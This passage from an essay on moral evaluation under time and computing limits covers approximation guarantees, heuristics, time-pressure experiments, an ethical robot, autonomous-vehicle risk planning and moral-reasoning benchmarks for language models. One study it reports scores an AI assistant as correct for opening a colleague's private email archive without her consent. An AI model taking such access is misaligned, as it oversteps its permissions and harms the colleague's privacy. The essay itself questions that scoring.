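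The proof is short. Suppose she has placed some ambulances and is still short of the best total. Adding all *k* positions from the best plan would close the gap. Because returns diminish, those positions add at least as much one at a time as they do together, so at least one of them would close 1/*k* of the gap by itself. Her rule picks the position that adds the most, so it closes at least that much too. After *k* picks, the remaining share of the gap is at most

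(1 − 1/*k*)^*k*,

which is always below 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent. With two ambulances, the guarantee is 75 per cent.

For example, an ambulance waiting point in the north of the town covers 50,000 people, one in the south covers a different 50,000, and one in the centre covers 30,000 from each group. With two ambulances, the rule picks the centre first and then either the north or the south, which adds 20,000 people for a total of 80,000. The best plan uses the north and south points and covers all 100,000.

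With this rule, the dispatcher can place ten ambulances among 200 possible points by evaluating fewer than 2,000 additions, instead of all of the about 22 million billion sets of ten points. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no fast method can guarantee a larger share for covering problems of this kind, unless all NP problems have fast methods.

Whether 63 per cent is close depends partly on the baseline. Suppose 900 of a thousand patients would survive without ambulances, and the best plan would save another 50. A plan that achieves 63 per cent of that benefit saves about 32, so 932 people survive instead of 950. That is 98 per cent of the number who would survive under the best plan, but 18 more people die than under that plan.

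The guarantee no longer holds if things are worth more together than apart. A ventilator and someone to operate it may each add nothing without the other. If the pair is worth 10 and each of two bandages is worth 1, an agent who has two picks and always takes the largest next gain will take the bandages, for a total of 2 instead of 10.

It also disappears if the picks use different amounts of a limited resource. Suppose a crew has ten minutes. One case takes six minutes and is worth 7, and two others take five minutes each and are worth 5 each. A natural rule is to take the case with the most value per minute first. That is the six-minute case, at about 1.17 per minute against 1 for the others, but it leaves only four minutes, too little for either of them. The crew achieves 7, when it could have achieved 10 by taking the two five-minute cases.

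The rule can do much worse than that. If a one-minute case is worth 2 and a ten-minute case is worth 10, it takes the short one and has no time for the other. To prevent this, the crew compares the rule's plan with the single most valuable case that fits into the time, and does whichever is worth more. This always achieves at least half the best total. The cases the rule takes, plus the first one it has no time for, are together worth at least as much as the best plan, because they would use all the available time at the best rates. So either the rule's cases or that first excluded case must be worth at least half as much as the best plan.

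### Approximation is not a general cure

These guarantees cover choosing between options whose values the agent already knows. Predicting their consequences is harder to approximate. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard in general.

The manager's rota for thirty paramedics shows why. If a method always estimated, to within a factor of two, the probability that the coin tosses satisfy her list, its estimate would be zero when no rota works and above zero when one does. Even such a rough estimate would therefore show whether a working rota exists.

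Estimating the probability to within one percentage point is easier. A computer can simulate the coin tosses 10,000 times and count how often they satisfy the list. But doctors and dispatchers usually need to know how likely something is given what they have just heard, so they can use only the simulated cases that match that evidence. If one patient in a billion has a certain combination of symptoms, the computer has to simulate about ten trillion patients to find 10,000 who have it, which takes nearly four months at a million a second. Dagum and Luby showed that, unless NP-hard problems have fast methods, no fast general method for such questions can guarantee an error below 50 percentage points, and always answering "50 per cent" already keeps the error within 50.

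The most probable explanation of some evidence is no easier to approximate. Kwisthout reported that no fast general method can guarantee getting even one fact in the explanation right, again assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast methods. He also proved that it is NP-hard to find any one of the thousand most probable explanations. We can see this by adding an unrelated fact with a thousand equally likely values, such as the exact shade of the caller's front door. The thousand best explanations then differ only in the door's shade, so a method that finds any of them also finds the best explanation of everything else.

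Yet people who write such programs often find that they run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij explained this in a letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), replying to cognitive scientists who claimed that the brain copes with intractable calculations by approximating them. They argued that approximate methods do well only on inputs for which the calculation, exact or approximate, is tractable. A theorist who claims that a mind can do the work therefore has to specify what restricts the problems it meets.

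A small treewidth, like that of the trolley network, is one helpful restriction, as long as each fact has only a few possible values. Kwisthout showed that, if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles is true, any general approximation method also needs a small treewidth to guarantee an explanation close to the best in value, resemblance or rank. Special methods may still work without one for particular kinds of network.

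A method that is likely, but not certain, to find the best explanation can be fast even for a network with a large treewidth, as long as one explanation is much more probable than the rest and some further conditions hold. Suppose one explanation has a probability of two thirds and a computer can draw explanations at random according to their probabilities. If it draws 25 and takes the most frequent, it will be right at least 95 per cent of the time. If the best explanation has a probability of only 2 per cent, 25 draws give almost no indication of which one it is. So this method works well for a man with all the usual signs of a heart attack, but badly for puzzling callers, for whom the dispatcher most needs help. Kwisthout (2016) wrote in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that people know less about what makes approximate inference tractable than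 about what makes exact inference tractable.

The philosopher Arnon Levy had another objection to the cognitive scientists' claim. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?* (2023), he argued that the mind doesn't approximate Bayesian rationality on any reasonable understanding of "approximate". He also considered a more modest claim, that the brain is rational given its limited resources. This could be true of a mind nowhere near the ideal, since someone who makes the best use of one second may still reach a very different answer from the one she would reach in an hour.

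### Good enough

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it, instead of looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. Suppose an agent has 99 options with random values between 0 and 100, and she accepts the first one worth at least 80. On average, she examines five options and gets one worth 90. If she examined all 99, the best would be worth 99 on average. Satisficing therefore gets her about 91 per cent of the value with about a twentieth of the work, although she has only about a 5 per cent chance of picking the best option.

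These figures depend on knowing that values go up to 100 and that values of 80 are fairly common. A dispatcher who holds out for a caller whose chance of survival would rise by 0.5 may wait all night, while one who accepts a rise of 0.05 will send the ambulance to almost anyone.

Moral philosophers have mostly treated satisficing as second best. Henry Richardson, for example, wrote that it "is not good enough. We can do better". The psychologist Gigerenzer (2010) rejected this view in *Moral Satisficing*. He used "satisficing" to mean any reliance on heuristics, not only Simon's rule, and defined heuristics as mental processes that ignore some of the information and don't try to find a maximum. He argued that heuristics can produce better results than calculation, as well as quicker ones.

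His main evidence comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of dividing money among assets in the best proportions, but when he invested for his own retirement, he put the same amount into each. When researchers gave Markowitz's method ten years of data, equal division still did better on several financial measures. With 50 assets, the method would need about 500 years of data to outperform equal division.

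Equal division is more accurate because it doesn't learn from the data, so chance variation in the data can't affect it. Suppose a dispatcher's card always overrates the benefit to one type of patient by 3 points, while a calculation from a few old records is right on average but typically misses by 5. The average squared error is 9 for the card and 25 for the calculation. The calculation needs nearly three times as many records to become more accurate than the card, because its squared error is inversely proportional to the number of records. An agent who estimates dozens of consequences from four answers over the telephone may likewise be less accurate than one who follows a fixed rule.

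Gigerenzer also argued against treating maximisation as an ideal to approximate, using the economic theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey published in 1956. According to this theory, if an agent can't meet one of the conditions for the best result, meeting more of the others may not bring the result any closer. For example, suppose taking a patient to a distant specialist hospital would benefit the patient by 5 units and harm the rest of the town by 6 while the ambulance is away. A dispatcher who ignores both effects uses the nearest hospital, which is right. If she learns only about the benefit, she sends the ambulance to the distant hospital, so considering more of the relevant facts makes her choice worse.

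This is a good warning against assuming that every extra fact helps. But it doesn't show that approximation always fails, since the rule for placing ambulances provably gets at least 63 per cent of the best total. The claim that equal division did better than Markowitz's method also depends on a standard for judging results. The investment example therefore counts against calculating as a way of choosing, but doesn't settle what the agent should be trying to achieve.

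Gigerenzer proposed that people's moral behaviour depends on a few social heuristics that they also use outside morality, such as doing what most of their peers do, dividing things equally, copying a partner's last move, and leaving a default unchanged. Their results depend on the surroundings. About 12 per cent of Germans had signed up as organ donors, while 99.9 per cent of Austrians were donors because they had not opted out. Gigerenzer thought that people in both countries were following the same rule of leaving the default unchanged. The difference in actual donations is much smaller. He cited an estimate that countries with opt-out systems have donation rates 25 to 30 per cent higher, after accounting for other influences.

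Dividing things equally can also produce inequality. Suppose parents have three children, three years apart, each child stays at home for 18 years, and the parents always divide their attention equally among the children at home. The eldest gets three years of their full attention, three years of half and twelve years of a third, which adds up to the equivalent of 8.5 years of full attention. The youngest also gets 8.5 years, but the middle child is never the only child at home and gets only 7.

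None of these heuristics guarantees that an agent will avoid grave wrongs. Gigerenzer noted that imitating peers can lead people to give to charity or to discriminate against minorities. In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, 65 per cent of participants followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Gigerenzer attributed such results to a heuristic of doing what an authority asks. He described how people behave and how to help them reach their existing goals, but he didn't claim that following a heuristic makes an act right.

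The minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is better suited to avoiding disasters. Gigerenzer reported that Leonard Savage suggested it for situations in which people don't know all the options, outcomes and probabilities. If one plan loses at most one patient and another usually saves more people but could lose five, an agent using the rule picks the first without considering how likely each outcome is. The rule fails if the agent includes the distant future, because every option could then lead to catastrophe.

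### Ignoring the distant future

Many consequentialists think that the distant future matters most, so a heuristic that ignores it needs a special defence. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) offered one in *Heuristics for clueless agents*. Clueless agents seem unable to reach any decision, and thinking properly about the long-term effects of everyday choices would demand too much of them. To solve both problems, Thorstad and Mogensen argued that a heuristic can be a rational way to decide even if it simplifies or ignores information about those effects. Their argument relies on Simon's distinction between a rational process and a rational act.

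*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether a rule's past success in coping with surprises gives reason to expect the same over the very long term. People have seen rules such as "the end doesn't justify the means" lead to unexpectedly good results, but only over periods they can observe.

This is a strong objection to the claim that heuristics bring us close to the best long-term outcome, but a weaker one to the claim that they are a reasonable way to decide. An agent can reasonably use a method with an unknown error if every other method has the same fault or takes far longer. On this defence, she may stop worrying about the distant future, but she still has no estimate of how much good her choice will do there.

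### Approximating an agreement

Other researchers start from contractualism, the view that what we should do depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) recommended that AI systems approximate such agreements with methods that take varying amounts of effort. The proposal builds on a psychological theory that people do the same. The most demanding method is to bring everyone together to negotiate. Easier ones are to simulate the negotiation, imagine everyone following a rule, or apply a rule that people have already settled on. A road sign that says "emergency vehicles only" is a low-effort substitute for an agreement. Someone who understands its purpose can work out that a doctor's car may pass in an emergency, while an ambulance driver on a social visit may not.

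Levine and colleagues suggested measuring an agreement by its Nash product, which multiplies together how much each person gains compared with having no agreement. An arrangement that gives two neighbours gains of 4 each scores 16, while one that gives them 9 and 1 scores only 9, although its total is larger. The agent then picks the method *m* that does best after subtracting its cost *C*:

maxₘ E[Πᵢ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)].

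Here, *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δ*u*ᵢ is how much person *i* gains from it, Π means multiplying these gains together, and E means the expected value.

The formula can't rank the dispatcher's options when she has one ambulance and four callers. Three callers gain nothing wherever she sends it, so every option has a product of zero. The callers could still have agreed on a policy before anyone knew who would fall ill, since everyone might gain from that. The choice of units can also affect which method the agent picks. Measuring one person's gains on a scale ten times larger multiplies every product by ten, which leaves the order of the arrangements the same. But the penalty for thinking doesn't change, so the agent may pick a slower method.

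To test the idea, Levine and colleagues gave 240 stories about AI agents to four language models available in 2025. Half the stories were easy cases, where the answer was to obey a rule, and half were hard ones, where breaking the rule would benefit everyone. In one hard case, an AI assistant can save a project and a $1.2 million bonus pool by opening a single work email in a colleague's private archive while she can't be reached. The models used four approaches: answering directly, following rules, simulating a negotiation, and choosing between rules and negotiation based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

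The models answered almost all the easy cases correctly, whichever approach they used. In the hard cases, they did badly when they followed rules and were nearly perfect when they simulated a negotiation, but negotiation produced the most text, which was the measure of computing effort. Choosing between the two approaches achieved high accuracy with less text than always negotiating. The smallest model, o4-mini, seemed to benefit most.

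The experiment shows that instructions can make a model put more effort into cases where the effort changes the answer. It gives much less evidence of how close the answers are to being morally right, because Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves. They asked what would benefit everyone, and told the negotiating models to look for the same thing and ignore their other ideas about rights. By this standard, the model should break the rule in every hard case and obey it in every easy one. Someone who thinks that only the colleague's actual consent would justify opening her archive would mark the hard cases the other way, and rule-following would then score best. Levine and colleagues acknowledged that future tests need a wider range of moral conflicts and cases more typical of those AI agents face.

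### Measuring the distance from an unknown best

An agent can sometimes tell how close its choice is to the best option, without knowing what that option is, by calculating a value that no option could exceed. Suppose the crew could treat part of a case and get a proportional part of its value. In ten minutes it would treat the whole six-minute case for 7 and then four fifths of a five-minute case for 4, which makes 11. No real plan can be worth more than this imaginary one, so a plan worth 7 must be at least about 64 per cent as good as the best. The true figure is 70 per cent.

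Another way is to test a quick method on problems small enough to solve exactly. A dispatch centre could compare its method's plans with the best plans for thousands of nights with ten calls each. This would show how well the method does on those nights, but nights with forty calls might contain conflicts that ten-call nights don't.

Simulation can also reveal errors in probabilities. *Calibrated Approximate Bayesian Inference*, by Xing, Nicholls and Lee, describes how to test an approximation when the exact calculation is intractable. The tester invents a true answer, simulates the evidence it would produce, runs the approximation on that evidence, and repeats this many times. If the approximation assigns a 90 per cent probability to a range, that range should contain the invented answer about 90 per cent of the time. This test detects overconfidence, but it assumes the model of the world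 is correct. If the model omits the effect of bednets on population, every simulation will omit it too.

Real trials don't have that fault, at least for effects that people can observe. A dispatch centre could use one card on randomly chosen nights and another on the rest, then count the survivors. If the first card saves 40 more people a year, it is at least 40 lives a year closer to the best possible card. But the centre still wouldn't know whether a third card would save another 400.

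All these methods need a scale for comparing options. Ross gave no formula for weighing a promise against a life, so nobody can calculate that a choice achieves 64 per cent of the best balance of duties. A consequentialist has a scale, but it has no useful upper limit for consequences in the distant future. A plan may secure 63 per cent of the benefits the dispatcher can foresee but a tiny or even negative share of all the benefits there will ever be.

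It is easier to measure how well an agent avoids grave wrongs, because an inspector can notice that a crew abandoned someone without knowing the best plan. If she checks 3,000 randomly chosen calls and finds no grave wrongs, she can be 95 per cent confident that they occur in no more than about one call in a thousand. She needs complete records and a clear idea of what counts as a grave wrong. If no one wrote down the promise to the elderly woman, the inspector can learn from the log only that the woman waited longer than the others.

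## What happens when people and machines judge against the clock?

An inspector can't tell from a dispatcher's log what the dispatcher would have decided with an hour to think. Psychologists test the effect of time pressure by giving the same dilemma to two similar groups and hurrying only one. Engineers have tested robots and driving software that must compare their options in time to act, and researchers have scored the moral reasoning that language models write out before they answer.

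### Hurried and distracted people

Most of the psychological experiments test Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. According to this theory, quick emotional reactions usually lead people to deontological answers, such as refusing to push the big man off the footbridge. Slower, more effortful thinking usually leads them to utilitarian answers, such as pushing him to save the five. If Greene is right, people who are rushed or distracted should give fewer utilitarian answers.

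In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2008), Greene and colleagues tested how cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, affected the moral judgments of 82 students. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes how each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time while single digits scrolled past below it. In one condition, to raise the load, the students also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task didn't change how often they gave utilitarian answers. It slowed those answers by 0.75 seconds on average but did not slow deontological ones.

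Greene and colleagues had predicted slower utilitarian answers, fewer of them, or both, so they counted the slowdown as support. A change in the answers would have been stronger evidence. People take longer over any choice when the options seem nearly equal, so a slow answer may reflect a close decision rather than a different way of thinking. This doesn't by itself explain why the digits slowed only utilitarian answers. But Baron and Gürçay later combined 26 experiments and found that response times did not reliably predict which answer people gave.

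In *Time and Moral Judgment* (2011), Suter and Hertwig found that time pressure changed people's answers to some moral dilemmas. In one experiment, with 67 participants, they limited how long some people had to answer. In another, with 80, they told some people to answer as fast as possible. In both, the hurried participants gave more deontological answers to dilemmas like the footbridge, in which the agent harms someone directly and people disagree about what to do. Hurrying made no difference in less personal dilemmas.

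*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. One group had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds. The other had to wait 35 seconds before answering, with no time limit after that. In a separate experiment with 311 Swedish students, some did a demanding attention task beforehand or had to remember seven-digit numbers while they answered, and the rest did easier versions of these tasks.

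Everyone answered four dilemmas. Two were the footbridge and the trolley with a switch. In the third, a hospital watchman could divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. In the fourth, passengers in an overloaded lifeboat could throw an injured person overboard to save the rest. The table shows the percentage of people who gave the utilitarian answer, which was to approve of the harmful act.

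| Dilemma | Within 35 seconds | After 35 seconds | Heavy load | Light load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66 | 59 | 67 | 72 |
| Footbridge | 25 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Fumes | 59 | 55 | 69 | 80 |
| Lifeboat, injured person will die anyway | 46 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| Lifeboat, injured person might live | not asked | not asked | 23 | 18 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 46 | 51 |

Neither time pressure nor cognitive load reliably changed the average answers. In the two trolley dilemmas, hurried people gave more utilitarian answers, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. Heavy load reliably changed answers only in the fumes dilemma, where it had the effect he predicted. Tinghög and colleagues also let people keep money or give it to charity, and found that neither manipulation affected their generosity.

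The time limit may mainly have stopped people from reading properly. The footbridge dilemma is about 120 words long in English, so someone who reads 240 words a minute has about five seconds left to think. If some people guessed, their answers would pull approval rates towards 50 per cent. That fits the footbridge dilemma, where approval rose from 15 to 25 per cent, but not the switch dilemma, where it moved away from 50, from 59 to 66 per cent.

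Changing one fact in the lifeboat story seems to have mattered far more than any of the attempts to hurry or distract people. After testing the first group of Swedish students, the experimenters changed the story so that the injured person was no longer certain to die whatever happened. Approval fell from about 71 per cent to about 21 per cent. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because different students answered the two versions, with slightly different distracting tasks.

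### First answers and final answers

In four studies reported in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), one of them with 101 participants, Bago and De Neys asked people to respond to moral dilemmas twice. People first answered under a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, then reconsidered for as long as they liked. When someone's final answer was utilitarian, their first answer had also been utilitarian more than 70 per cent of the time. In most of these cases, therefore, people hadn't used the extra time to overcome a deontological reaction.

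Asking the same people twice reveals changes of mind that a comparison of two groups would miss. If ten people in a hundred switch one way and ten switch the other, the average stays the same. But asking twice may discourage switching, because people have just committed to an answer.

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies used time limits, distracting tasks, instructions to think carefully, and ways of tiring people out, such as keeping them awake. On average, people with more opportunity to think gave slightly more utilitarian answers. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12) and narrowly missed statistical significance. If the answers are normally distributed, a random person from the group with more opportunity to think has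 about a 52 per cent chance of being more utilitarian than a random person from the other group.

Even this estimate may be too high. Few small studies with results against Greene's theory had appeared in print, which suggests that researchers or journals had held others back. When Rehren used a standard method to account for the missing results, the estimated effect fell to −0.02. Another correction gave −0.11, but that method tends to overcorrect.

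A defender of the theory could reply that many experiments failed to change how people think. Among studies that checked whether they had done so and reported success, the average effect was 0.11, which was statistically significant. But this didn't differ reliably from the effect in the other studies, and publication bias could have raised it. The effect was also no larger when Rehren considered only personal dilemmas, for which the theory should work best; the average there was 0.03. Effects varied more across studies than chance would explain, and they were larger among students and Europeans, which nobody had predicted.

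### Is a hurried answer a worse one?

Even if the experiments had found a large effect, we would need to know which answers are right before concluding that hurry makes moral judgement worse. Under time pressure, approval of pushing the man rose by ten percentage points. A utilitarian should count that as an improvement, while someone who thinks pushing him is murder should count it as a decline. The experiment can't show which of them is right.

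The labels also describe people's answers, not the thinking behind them. Someone may approve of pushing the man because it would save more lives, or because they don't mind harming strangers. Someone who refuses to push him may have thought for ten minutes about what would happen if people no longer felt safe on bridges.

Both sides can still agree on some signs of bad judgement, such as when the order in which someone reads two dilemmas changes what she thinks of them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested for this in professional philosophers and other academics, in the largest study that Rehren included. The order and wording of the problems affected the philosophers as much as the others, and making people wait and reflect didn't reduce these effects.

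*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* found clearer harm from time pressure. Participants played a game in which each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. They could then punish the other player. Under time pressure, people who had played fairly punished cheats less often. People also punished fair partners more often and became more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened. These are worse decisions if punishment is meant to protect cooperation.

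In all these experiments, thinking for longer harmed nobody, whereas the dispatcher's callers get worse while she thinks. To measure the effect of such delays, experimenters have to make the outcome depend on when people decide as well as what they decide, as a 2014 robot experiment did.

### A robot that changed its mind too often

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a program that simulated the robot and its surroundings. Every half second, it simulated the next ten seconds for each of about thirty possible moves, which it could do because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. The simulator ran on a laptop because the robot's own computer was too weak, and a motion-tracking system supplied everyone's position.

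The robot had to cross an arena about two metres wide without driving into a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, standing in for a human, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. Winfield and colleagues illustrated the decision with four possible moves and a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
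| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the human's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule requires the robot to choose a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it must choose the move that is least dangerous for the human. Here it turns right and risks a slow collision to keep the human out of the hole. With one "human" in the arena, the real robot succeeded in every run.

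The experimenters then added a second "human", the same distance from the hole as the first. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) reported that the robot saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14.

In those 14 runs the robot had enough time to save one of the two "humans". It would start towards one, detect that the other was in danger too, and turn round. The program favoured moves towards any "human" that the simulation predicted would be in danger. When both were in danger, nothing in the program favoured one over the other, and small changes in position could change which one the robot moved towards. The robot's controller also kept no record of its previous actions, so nothing committed it to finishing a rescue it had started.

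Changing direction can leave the robot too little time to rescue either "human". Suppose, for illustration, that it needs five seconds to reach either one, and each will fall in after seven. If it drives towards one for a second and a half and then returns to its starting point, it has used three seconds and still needs five to reach the other, so it arrives a second too late. The 19 successful runs depended largely on luck. Because the robots started at slightly different places and times, the simulation sometimes detected one danger before the other, and the robot made its first rescue before the choice became difficult.

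Faster simulation would not have removed the tie, so the robot needed a rule for breaking it, such as picking one "human" at random and finishing that rescue. Winfield had left out such a rule on purpose, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose it. A reader of his post pointed out that the robots in Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* already had such a rule. If two choices seem equally bad, they pick one at random and stick to it.

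Sticking to a choice whatever happens would cause other mistakes, for example if the chosen "human" turned away from the hole without help. A better rule might let the robot switch only when the expected gain exceeds the loss from turning round. An anytime algorithm has the same weakness as Winfield's robot if each new answer can undo what the agent has already started.

Within its tiny world, the robot came close to a full evaluation. Twice a second, it compared every move on its list by the only factor in its theory. But the programmers had chosen the list, limited its predictions to ten seconds ahead and decided how bad a collision was. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield quoted a description of the robot as attending to "one kind of moral consideration", and he did not claim that it could find the right act all things considered.

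### Sharing out risk on the road

Self-driving cars have to weigh several moral considerations at once, among faster and less predictable road users. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp wrote software for this, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022, published in a journal in 2023). The program generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each creates for every road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of acceptability, picks the one with the lowest penalty score from the best level available, follows it for one time step, and then repeats the process.

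Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and a formula based on American crash records estimates the harm. The formula depends heavily on how much a collision changes someone's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 14 metres a second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms including the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 13 metres a second and the car's by less than 1.

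The software combines five principles:

- **Overall risk:** make the average risk to road users as low as possible.
- **Equality:** make the differences between their risks small.
- **The worst-off:** make the greatest harm anyone could suffer as small as possible, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** give less weight to the risk of people who create danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.
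- **Maximum acceptable risk:** reject any path above a fixed level of risk, unless there is no alternative.

The last principle works like a prohibition. If overtaking a cyclist is too risky, the car stays behind, even if overtaking would save a lot of time. The other four contribute to a weighted sum, along with speed and comfort. If no path is acceptable, the software ignores speed and comfort and considers only risk.

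A weighted sum can lead to results that nobody wants. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the cyclist a risk of 5 in 10,000, and another gives each of them 5 in 10,000. From the first path to the second, the average risk rises from 3 to 5 in 10,000, but the difference between the two people falls from 4 to 0. With equal weights, the average and the difference add up to 7 for the first path and 5 for the second. If nothing else separates the paths, the car will choose the second, which raises the passenger's risk without lowering the cyclist's. This problem disappears if equality has less than half the weight of average risk.

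Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests and argued that society should agree on the weights used in practice. In a later dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) took weights from a survey of people's preferences. A survey can show which weights people prefer, but they may not have noticed if those weights produce this result.

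The team compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which considers only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignores risk, in 2,000 simulated traffic situations. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one did, while the risks to the car itself were similar. The harm in simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, but pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, perhaps because there were few accidents to compare.

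Because the other road users in these simulations followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, the team left out the responsibility principle and tested only the other four. A related paper, *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), tested the limit on acceptable risk in 2,000 simulated situations and found that lowering the limit could reduce the risks.

Geisslinger and colleagues reported no time for a single planning step, so their results don't show whether the software is fast enough to drive. The only published clue is on the code's web page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Running all 2,000 situations takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor, or about 14 minutes of processing per situation. If a situation lasts ten seconds, that is more than 80 times slower than real time. But the figure includes saving large log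 files, and engineers can usually make research code much faster. In February 2023 the team's university, TUM (2023), announced that it would test the software on the road in a research vehicle.

Some of the omissions are deliberate. The software ignores age and sex, as ethics committees recommend, and doesn't judge whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. Others make the calculation manageable. The software rates a path by its highest momentary risk of collision with each road user, so a brief danger counts the same as an equally high one that lasts. It also can't distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is running for his life. The team acknowledged this case and thought no program would ever have enough information to be perfect.

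### Do language models judge better if they think for longer?

Language models can take the pedestrian's reasons into account if someone has described them. Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *MoReBench* (2025) tests this reasoning separately from the verdict. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether an AI system that allocates medicine should bend its reporting rules to help sick children. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, and in others it must act on its own.

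The researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. For each dilemma, one of them listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and another reviewed the list. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, positive or negative. A chain of reasoning scores 100 if it satisfies every positive item and no negative one. Because there are 23,018 items, another language model marks the reasoning. It agreed fairly well with human markers.

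The lists don't favour a particular verdict. To check, the researchers had experts write good arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. These scores also show that the lists are demanding, since even experts trying to reason well left out much of what other experts wanted.

The fourteen models, all available in 2025, were good at avoiding harmful advice. On average they satisfied 81 per cent of the items about harm, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other. The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5 and 41.5 per cent, than those calculated from the individual models' results, but the gap is about the same. Results in mathematics, programming and general knowledge did not predict the scores, so although newer models may do better, progress in mathematics isn't evidence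 that they do.

Longer responses tended to earn more points. In all five model families the researchers compared, a smaller model outscored the largest. They suggested that smaller models have to write out steps that larger ones can take without writing them down, which gives the smaller models more chances to earn points. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

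The correction for length can change which model ranks higher. It multiplies each model's average score by 1,000 and divides the result by the average number of characters in its reasoning. A model that scores 50 with 1,000 characters keeps its 50, while one that scores 80 with 2,000 characters drops to 40. The researchers wanted to reward efficient thinking because people also have to decide in limited time. But the test has no deadline, and nothing in the dilemmas justifies that exact penalty for longer reasoning. A dispatcher would gladly accept longer reasoning for a routine decision about next month's rota, but not during an emergency call.

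*MoReBench* can't establish that more computing improves moral judgement, because it compares different models and doesn't give one model varying amounts of time. Levine and colleagues came closer. Using their own answer key, they found that the same models did better in hard cases with the approach that produced more text. In *MoReBench*, experts decided what counts as good reasoning, and about seven in ten of them came from the United States or Britain.

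It is also unclear how much the written reasoning determines what a model does. For some commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of that reasoning. Scores for reasoning and for final answers were weakly correlated before the correction for length and moderately correlated after it, but neither correlation was statistically significant. A model might therefore list every consideration the experts wanted and then give advice that ignores them.

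### What the experimenters did in advance

In every one of these tests, somebody did part of the moral evaluation before the agent started.

| Test | Who found the facts | Options | How far ahead | Deadline | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinghög and colleagues | the experimenters, in a short text | 2 | until the deaths in the story | 35 seconds, for one group | none, only which answer people gave |
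| Winfield and colleagues | a tracking system and the programmers | about 30 | 10 seconds | half a second for each choice | whether the "humans" fell in |
| Geisslinger and colleagues | the simulation, apart from predicted movements | many paths | the next stretch of driving | none reported | estimated risk and harm |
| *MoReBench* | the writers of the dilemmas | usually 2 | no fixed limit | none | the experts' lists |

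None of the tests required the agent to gather missing information, which takes up most of the dispatcher's minute. A person who reads about the footbridge knows for certain that the man's body will stop the trolley, but nobody on a real footbridge could know this. The psychological experiments therefore test how people compare two options whose outcomes are already known. An agent could get a perfect score and still fail at the rest of the evaluation.

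In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with philosophers and other people on several skills needed for moral evaluation, including picking out the morally relevant facts and recognising when information is missing. In standard dilemmas, which contain few irrelevant details, the models generally did better than people without training in philosophy. When the relevant facts were hidden among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people without that training.

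An emergency call is more like the second set of stories, because callers mention the dog, the neighbours and last year's operation along with the chest pain.

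## Does the impossibility of full evaluation count against a moral theory?

Suppose that nobody, human or machine, can sort out all these details and compare every option before it is too late for the man with chest pain. Critics of utilitarianism have long taken this to be a fault in the theory, and their argument has three premises:

1. A moral theory must be able to guide action.
2. It can guide an action only if the agent can work out what it requires before the time to act has passed.
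3. No agent can do this with a theory that counts all the consequences.

They conclude that any such theory fails.

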